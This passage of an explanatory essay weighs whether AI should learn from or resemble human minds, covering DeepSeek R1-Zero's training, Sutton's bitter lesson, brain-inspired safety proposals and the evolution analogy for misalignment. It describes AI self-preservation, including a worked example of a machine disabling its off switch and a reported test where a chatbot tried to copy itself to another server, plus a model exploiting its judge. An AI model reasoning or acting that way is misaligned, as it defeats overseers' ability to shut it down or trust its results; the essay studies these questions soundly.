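Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and the reward depends only on correctness. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

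On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average for human competitors. It reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the model's most common answer out of 16 for each problem. The model's answers also grew longer, and it went back over its work more often.

But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through, and the model was weak at tasks like writing. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek brought back a few thousand worked examples in a conversational style. Most of their content came from R1-Zero's own correct answers. People rewrote some of these to sound more natural, and a language model rewrote others in the same style. DeepSeek says its motive was "primarily product-driven", since users like reasoning that reads like a person's thoughts.

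| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
| After training on the conversational examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| After more reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% |

DeepSeek blames the drop in mathematics on the small number of examples. Further training made up for it on AIME but not on the Chinese olympiad. A reward for sticking to one language also slightly lowered performance. Making the model reason in a way people can follow therefore seems to have made it perform somewhat worse, though DeepSeek considered the trade-off worthwhile.

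### Where trial and error can start

The "Zero" in R1-Zero's name is a little misleading, because the model went without human demonstrations only in its second stage of training, after a first stage that consisted almost entirely of them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, points out that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on top of an existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. That model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code.

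This matters because trial and error needs an occasional success. The base model solved 15.6 per cent of the AIME problems at the first attempt. If it had that chance on every problem, 16 attempts would include a right answer about 93 per cent of the time (1 − 0.844^16). Real problems vary in difficulty, but the model could still learn from plenty of them. If a network with random weights had to produce ten particular tokens in order, picking each from 100,000, its chance would be one in 10^50, so it would practically never earn a reward for a right answer. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play.

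DeepSeek's failures support this. Its first attempts, with smaller models, did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and it concluded that the method depends heavily on how capable the base model is.

DeepSeek admits that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero could have picked up its reasoning from other AI models. To test this, the researchers applied the method to a small mathematics model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for a conventionally trained version. The method can therefore produce new ability without reasoning models to copy, but it still needs a base model that has learned from people.

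Imitation can work better than trial and error if the teacher is good enough. A medium-sized model that learned by its own trial and error scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, while one that imitated R1's answers scored 72.6 per cent. Because the second model imitated another machine, it was limited by R1's ability rather than a person's.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument against relying on human knowledge in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation outperform others "by a large margin". Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of computing power. If that were true, building in what they know about chess or speech would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing keeps getting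 cheaper, so simpler methods that use far more of it eventually overtake theirs.

*The bitter lesson of AI research* quotes his second point, that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex. He thinks researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build in only methods that can discover such things.

Language models are an awkward case for this argument because they use enormous amounts of computation to learn human knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Sutton calls them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They became far more capable by scaling up, but he expects the finite amount of text on the internet to limit further gains.

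Sutton and Javed base their alternative on the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. Any model of the world will therefore be a rough approximation, and an agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. A language model can't do this by changing its weights, because they stay fixed while people use it. Sutton also rejects training on artificial data, because a program that generates it can only produce a small and inaccurate version of the world. Javed adds that people would have to decide what good data looks like, using the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. No one could write its training data without first working out how such a drone should fly, but the drone could learn from its own flights.

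One of the hosts objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that teams of engineers have to keep correcting the simulation, and asked why the machine shouldn't make the corrections itself. That is a good argument for learning on the job, but it isn't evidence that anyone has a working method. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop one, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

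Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and he expects future robots to begin as copies of earlier ones. This leaves room for pretraining as a starting point, but he objects that developers stop the learning too soon. R1-Zero's results partly address his worry about the limits of the internet, though not his worry about learning after release. Its reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions, whether or not anyone had written them down before.

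Sutton does not object to every kind of imitation either. His own field, reinforcement learning, drew heavily on psychologists' experiments on how animals learn, so it began partly by copying a biological mechanism.

### What people can do that machines couldn't

In 2017 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and three colleagues argued nearly the opposite in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They thought machines should have the kinds of understanding that appear early in childhood, such as a basic grasp of how objects move and what other people want. Sutton lists objects and other agents among the things to leave out. Lake and his colleagues also thought machines should learn causes rather than just patterns, and build new ideas by combining old ones.

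"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses the example of *Frostbite*, an Atari video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind had trained a network on about 924 hours of the game, and it scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for two hours. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or finishing each level at the last moment, without hundreds of hours of retraining.

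This was a strong criticism of the systems of the time, which lacked these abilities. But an ability can arise in more than one way. Lake and his colleagues didn't insist that engineers build these abilities in by hand, and language models have since acquired at least some of them from text. A present-day model can explain how a dropped cup will fall, or why a friend might be offended, though nobody programmed in a theory of physics or psychology.

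Researchers in NeuroAI, a field that combines neuroscience and AI, want to copy mechanisms instead. In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and many colleagues argued that AI should learn from the skills animals share, such as moving through an unpredictable world, before turning to those that only people have. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam as well as a real beaver does.

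Supporters of brain-inspired AI can point to some past successes, such as the convolutional network, which was the standard design for image recognition for many years and took its basic idea from studies of the visual cortex. But the transformer owes little to neuroscience, and vision models became less like the visual system as they improved past a certain level of accuracy. Brains have been a useful source of ideas, and robotics is the field that most obviously still needs new ones, but neither fact shows that the next important idea will come from studying the brain.

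### How much data people and models need

The best argument that people still have something to teach is how little data they use. Suppose a child hears 20,000 words a day, which is a generous guess. In 15 years that comes to

20,000 × 365 × 15 ≈ 110 million words

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from roughly 11 trillion words, or 100,000 times as many. A Go professional who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played 45 times as many in its first three days.

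Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and doesn't make some of the mistakes that models make. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme, which would explain why they do very well on tests and then reintroduce a bug they have just fixed. This is his impression, and he has no measurements for it.

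The 100,000-fold gap exaggerates the difference in learning ability. Children also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution. The model learns about far more subjects than any child. Machines can also learn some things from much less text. In BabyLM, a competition that limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, the best models of 2023 did about as well on a test of English grammar as models trained on trillions of words, although the BabyLM models went over the same text many times.

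Pretrained models may also need little data for a new task. Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests this, though practice with similar puzzles could also explain that efficiency. Models' heavy use of data is mostly a problem where data is scarce, as in Javed's drone example, or where each attempt is slow or dangerous.

### Which facts about people matter

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) thought that whether facts about human minds should influence the design of AI depended on the purpose. A researcher testing a theory of human thought has to build a program that matches human thought, while someone who wants a useful machine can achieve the same result by any means. Yudkowsky called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template".

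But he warned that a builder who leaves out part of the human design should first find out what that part does, and then supply something else that does it. Early AI researchers left out the senses because they assumed that the senses were irrelevant to general intelligence. He thought this was a mistake, but he also saw that the failure of those programs proved very little by itself. The programs lacked other human parts too, such as legs, so one would have to show what the senses in particular contribute.

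Text-only language models later did far better without senses than his paper would suggest. This doesn't necessarily refute him, because people who could see and hear wrote the text, so it may supply some of what the senses would have provided.

Yudkowsky's rule also applies to emotion. If emotions give people early feedback on whether they are on the right track, as Sutskever suspects, a machine could instead use a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong, whereas R1-Zero got feedback only on its final answer. DeepSeek had doubts about training a value function for reasoning, because it is hard to judge a partial answer that the model may later revise. Sutskever expects researchers to solve this. He also thinks a machine can do the same things without a value function, only more slowly. If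 so, engineers can leave out emotion, at least for this purpose, as long as they find another source of early feedback or can train the machine for longer.

### When imitation sets a ceiling

A machine that learns only by imitation can still do better than the people it imitates. Suppose 11 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time, so a machine that always predicts the most common answer will beat every one of them. A machine can also combine what specialists in different fields know. But it can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, because its training rewards repeating the mistake.

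To get past that limit, a machine needs a test of success that doesn't depend on resembling people, and it has to pass the test often enough to learn from it. Go meets both conditions, as do mathematics problems with checkable answers. Imitation is only a first stage in these domains, and in Go a machine can skip it.

There is no such test for good writing. DeepSeek found that when another model judged the answers, R1 could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of improving. DeepSeek therefore relied on human-made examples for such tasks and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning with a model as judge. So training a model to write still starts from human taste, and human taste is still the standard for the result.

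Many jobs fall somewhere in between. A medical system that learned from doctors' decisions could in principle also learn from whether patients recovered. But recovery can take years and depends on much besides the treatment, and nobody would let the system try 16 treatments on every patient to see which worked. Imitation itself would not stop such a system from surpassing doctors, but collecting the evidence it needed could take a long time.

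## Whether a human-like mind would be safer

Some researchers want machines to be more like people to make them safer rather than more capable. A machine could resemble people in its behaviour, its desires or the way its mind works. These similarities don't always go together. For example, a chatbot that writes like a person may not have our desires or anything like our brain.

### Why a familiar mind appeals

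*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews how neuroscience could make AI safer. It describes people as an attractive model because they cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, understand what a speaker means and can cooperate.

People also have a lifetime of practice at predicting other people. Mineault and colleagues worry about "alien errors", such as a vision system that mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel because it relies on the background. Human errors are easier to plan for. A road designer knows that tired drivers miss signs and can put up bigger ones. But experience with people helps predict an AI only if the likeness goes deep enough. When a chatbot apologises, people naturally expect it to behave like someone who is sorry, but the apology alone doesn't show that it will.

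Animals are also good at balancing goals. A thirsty zebra has to decide whether to risk a waterhole full of crocodiles, and zebras that often chose badly left few descendants. Engineers usually combine goals by adding them up. For Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics (don't harm people, obey them, protect yourself), this would give

L = β₁ × Law₁ + β₂ × Law₂ + β₃ × Law₃

where L is the quantity that training tries to improve and each β is the weight of a law. Mineault and colleagues say that in practice one term tends to dominate the rest. That matters because a common fear is of a machine that pursues one goal at the expense of everything else. Sutskever told Patel that people are only partly like reinforcement learning agents, because they tire of one reward and go after another.

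Finally, social instincts lead most people to care about at least some others, so humans are a working example of general intelligence combined with concern for other minds.

Mineault and colleagues recommend copying only selected features of the human mind, which requires knowing how those features work. They don't claim that people are safe. People fight wars and favour their own group, and copying an admirable person wouldn't guarantee an admirable machine, since even identical twins can lead very different lives.

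### Copying the social instincts

Byrnes has the most detailed plan for doing this. His series of posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, more than 90 per cent of the brain, includes the cortex and learns from scratch. In the Steering Subsystem, roughly the hypothalamus and brainstem, circuits specified by the genome supply the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem. For example, sugar on the tongue triggers a reward, and the cortex learns that bakeries are worth visiting.

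Byrnes thinks that an adult's learned knowledge is far too complicated to take apart, but that innate drives are relatively simple. Researchers could work out the drives that underlie kindness and moral feeling, edit them, and build them into an AGI that learns in a brain-like way. In the series' conclusion, Byrnes gives this research five stars and gives minus five to working out the details of the brain's learning algorithm, because Byrnes wants people to know how to use a brain-like AGI safely long before anyone can build one. According to an automatic summary posted under *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, the latest revision also makes the design of reward functions a priority.

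The idea has support from neuroscience. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, written by someone who proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain, calls Byrnes's account a remarkable synthesis. But no one knows how the social signals work. Sutskever pointed out to Patel that a genome can easily make an animal like a smell, by connecting the sensor for a chemical to the neurons that signal reward. There is no sensor for being well thought of, and the brain needs a lot of processing to work out what others think. He considered whether the genome might reward activity at a fixed place in the cortex, but rejected the idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half, so the locations can't be fixed.

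Sutskever also thinks these desires evolved recently and quickly. If so, the mechanism may be fairly simple, as Byrnes hopes, though no one has found it.

Another approach is to measure the brain's rewards. Many neuroscientists think that certain dopamine neurons report a prediction error, δ, the difference between how well things went and how well the animal expected them to go. In the simplest model,

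δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward, V is how much future reward the animal expects from its situation, and γ discounts rewards that come later. Anyone who knew δ, γ and both values of V could solve for r. If δ is 3, V rises from 5 to 6 and γ is 1, the reward was 3 − 6 + 5 = 2.

In practice, the signals differ between neurons and change with the animal's state, for example when it is hungry. Inferring rewards from behaviour is hard for a different reason, which is that different drives can produce the same actions. Someone who takes soup to a sick neighbour may feel sympathy, want approval or expect a favour in return. An engineer who copied the desire for approval by mistake might get a machine that was kind only while people were watching. Mineault and colleagues list the difficulty of identifying the brain's real objectives as a major obstacle.

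### Empathy and domestication

Sutskever suggests that concern for others might arise without a special instinct. He thinks we understand other people with the same circuits we use to understand ourselves, because that is the most efficient way, and that empathy follows. He would aim for an AI that cares about all sentient life. If the AI is itself sentient, this might be easier than making it care only about humans. Patel objects that most sentient beings would then eventually be AIs, so human interests might count for little, and Sutskever admits that his aim may not be the best one. His account of empathy also has a problem, because someone can understand a feeling without sharing it, as a good con artist understands a victim's hopes.

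Mineault and colleagues propose "AI domestication", which would train AI in stages that roughly follow animal evolution, from movement to social life and language. They compare the result to dogs, which can learn to live with people partly because dogs and humans already share many social and emotional mechanisms.

Known stages could also make training much faster, just as working subassemblies shorten a designer's search in Moravec's argument. That is a reason to expect capable machines sooner, but faster training wouldn't make them kinder.

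The dog comparison is also of limited reassurance, because people bred dogs over many generations, could get rid of the vicious ones, and were always much cleverer than the dogs. The proposed curriculum includes predators, prey and competition, so an agent trained on it could learn aggression before it learned cooperation.

### What else evolution left in us

Natural selection favoured any drive that led to more descendants, whether or not it was pleasant for others. Karpathy lists fear, anger, status, dominance, power-seeking and self-preservation among the results. A faithful copy of a human mind would have all of these.

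A human-like AI would also have advantages that no person has had. If it ran 100 times as fast as a brain, it would get through a year's thinking in less than four days, and its owner could make a thousand copies of it. People behave well partly because others can punish them and because no individual can do much alone. We have little experience of how human instincts work without those limits, and many absolute rulers, who faced fewer of them, have behaved badly.

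Byrnes's plan allows for editing out the dangerous drives, but they may not be separate from the useful ones. Anger at cheats can make a person violent, but it also helps sustain cooperation by deterring cheating. Wanting to be respected can turn into a hunger for status, but it can also stop someone from breaking a promise. Removing one drive might change a mind in ways its designers didn't expect, just as the mice with better memories turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

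Human likeness is not enough to make a machine safe. Copying only human social instincts is more promising, provided researchers can identify them and test the machine while it is still too weak to do much harm.

### LeCun and Zador on machines that never evolved

Another response is to leave out evolution's drives. In 2019, LeCun and Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. The two were linked in our ancestors, who were violent primates and used intelligence to gain power and produce offspring. But intelligence only provides the means to reach a goal. An AI didn't have to survive natural selection, so it needs no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people give it.

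They support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. These examples are good evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate, but much weaker evidence about self-preservation, since all of these animals try to stay alive.

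Machines may also face a kind of selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, discusses LeCun and Zador's claim and examines how far natural selection can explain advanced AI. The "commercial evolution" that Karpathy describes is one example of selection acting on machines. He expects it to produce flattery, which is a different fault from wanting to rule. The danger would be greater if models could copy themselves without permission, because those best at avoiding deletion would become more common.

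### Why almost any goal gives a reason to survive

Even without evolutionary selection, a machine could have a reason to keep itself running. Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) that a sufficiently intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals we gave it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a machine's only goal is to finish a task. It has a 90 per cent chance of success if it keeps running, but a 20 per cent chance of being switched off before it can finish. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90 per cent. The machine would have the same reason to disable the switch whether the task was curing a disease or counting paper clips.

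The argument assumes that the machine knows about the switch, can interfere with it, and cares more about the outcome than about obeying. If it counted disobedience as worse than losing 18 percentage points of success, it would leave the switch alone. But its builders would have to make it value obedience that much, which may not be easy. According to the same summary, Byrnes's revised series treats this kind of self-preservation as likely but not inevitable in highly capable systems that care about future outcomes.

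LeCun and Zador are therefore probably right that a machine needn't want status or power for its own sake, but this doesn't make it safe to switch off. The two kinds of self-preservation still differ in practice. A machine that wants to survive only to finish its work has no reason to resist being switched off once the work is done, or if its replacement would do the work just as well, whereas most people in that position would still want to live.

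### A chatbot that seemed to want to live

Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, recalls the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer HAL begs an astronaut not to shut it down. Boudry notes that HAL appears to have a desire to survive, "or at least to perform it with uncanny plausibility". Real chatbots raise the same doubt about whether they want to survive or only act as if they do.

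Hinton has described a test in which a chatbot seemed to try to preserve itself, and concluded, "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine looked at the instructions and found that the chatbot had been told to pursue a goal about global energy use at all costs because nothing else mattered. The test material also explained how the chatbot could copy itself to a new server. Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's safety document on its Claude 4 models.

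Because the chatbot had those instructions, the test is weak evidence that it had a survival instinct. It may have been pursuing the goal, which would fit Hinton's argument. It may have been continuing a familiar story, since its training text includes many stories about computers that refuse to be shut down. Or it may have taken the copying instructions as a hint about what to do next.

Further tests could help to separate pursuit of the goal from imitation:

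| Change to the test | If the chatbot is pursuing the goal | If it is imitating stories |
|---|---|---|
| Its replacement will pursue the same goal equally well | It should stop trying to survive | It may carry on, as a character in a film would |
| The situation no longer resembles science fiction | It should make the same choice | It should try to survive less often |
| No one gives it a goal | It should have no reason to survive | It may still plead for its life |

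These are predictions, not results, and a real model could be doing some of both.

Imitation also weakens LeCun and Zador's argument. Language models didn't evolve, but the people who wrote their training text did, so human drives can get into a model through the text. Karpathy says these systems are still rooted in animal intelligence because they learn from what humans have made. A model that only imitates these drives can still do damage. If it has access to a company's servers and copies itself without permission, it causes the same trouble whether it is pursuing a goal or acting out a story.

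### What contraception might show about training

Evolution also comes into the debate as an example of training that went wrong. Yudkowsky and others argue roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, through an individual's own offspring and those of relatives. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The people it produced don't aim at inclusive genetic fitness. They want sex, food, friends and children, and many use contraception.
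3. So training a machine very hard for one thing may produce a machine that wants something else.

The difference was hard to see among our ancestors, because wanting sex and caring for children usually spread their genes. It became obvious once people invented reliable contraception. A machine might similarly do what its designers want during training and then, with new abilities or in new circumstances, turn out to have been pursuing a different goal.

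Contraception is an imperfect example because people limited their families long before modern methods, sometimes by neglecting or killing infants, and most people still want children and look after them. Arguably, evolution gave us several competing desires, and we still have all of them. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and argues that humans are an enormous success in evolutionary terms. The human population has grown from fewer than 10 million before farming to more than 8 billion now.

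That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the mismatch must quickly lead to disaster, but it doesn't answer the worry about aims. If people could live happily forever as computer programs, many would readily give up their DNA, however much the population had grown before then.

*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between supporters of the two sides, includes the more direct objection that engineers routinely and successfully train networks to do very specific tasks. This is true in the situations that engineers test. The worry is that the networks may behave differently in situations no one has tested, and ordinary success at a task can't rule that out.

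### Pope's objection

Pope argues that the mismatch between people and genetic fitness is no evidence about AI. Evolution shaped the brain's rewards and its way of learning, and each new brain then learns its values from its own experience. Ancestral and modern people are therefore the results of separate training runs on different data, so we should expect them to behave differently. In his view, the contraception argument mistakenly treats humans as a system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one.

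He thinks that learning within one lifetime is the better comparison, because experience directly adjusts the system that acts, as it does when a network is trained. He adds that evolution had almost no chance of making people care about genetic fitness. Our ancestors had no concept of it, so they didn't vary in how much they cared about it, and selection had nothing to work on.

Even on Pope's comparison, a learner can end up wanting something other than its reward. Suppose pressing a button would give you the greatest possible pleasure but kill a member of your family. Most people wouldn't press it, although pleasure is one of the signals that trained them, because they learned to love particular people and that love now matters more to them than pleasure. Pope accepts this example. It is partly reassuring, because it shows people keeping values they acquired earlier. Learned values also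 tend to have an understandable connection to past experience, which is better than having no connection to training.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked why it should comfort us that a mind's aims depend on the details of its training, when developers keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods. Pope answered that aims have to come from somewhere, and that anyone would expect them to come from training. That is true, but developers still have to get the details of that training right.

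Mowshowitz also argued that if people consciously tried to spread their genes, we would surely find this encouraging about AI, so the fact that they don't must be at least somewhat discouraging. Pope replied that such a world was close to impossible to begin with.

Their disagreement comes down to how likely people were to end up not caring about genetic fitness if training usually produces the intended aims. We can start by giving that hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent and assume that, if it is false, this outcome was certain.

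| Chance that people wouldn't care about genetic fitness, even if training usually works | Probability that training usually works, given that they don't |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 98% | 49.5% |

The first row follows from 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), and the others follow in the same way. Mowshowitz is right that the evidence is discouraging, but if Pope is right about how evolution works, the evidence barely changes the estimate.

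Pope's account of the mechanism is convincing for networks whose weights stay fixed after training. Evolution couldn't correct a child's values as they formed, whereas developers can test a model throughout training and change the rewards. Evolution would be a closer comparison if a machine kept learning for years after its release and new experiences shaped its aims without anyone checking them. Developers would then set only the starting conditions for that learning, roughly as the genome does for a child.

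### Which worries would remain in an alien mind

A machine that wasn't human-like would have no particular reason to want status or revenge, or to fear death for its own sake. But it would also lack the benefits of likeness, such as making errors people can anticipate. Byrnes's proposal to install human social instincts in a machine would work only if the machine were a good deal like a human, because those instincts act on a brain that learns in a certain way. In a very different machine, they might do nothing or produce something quite unlike kindness.

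Hinton's argument about survival requires only a machine that plans towards a goal, and the worry that training may produce unintended aims requires only one that learns. Neither depends on evolution being a good model of AI development, so refuting the contraction argument wouldn't refute them. A person could also use a perfectly obedient machine to do harm, whatever its mind was like.

Today's language models learned from people but don't work like brains, so a model may show a human drive in one conversation and not in the next. Developers therefore can't assume that a model has human motives or that it lacks them, and have to test how it behaves when someone is about to shut it down.
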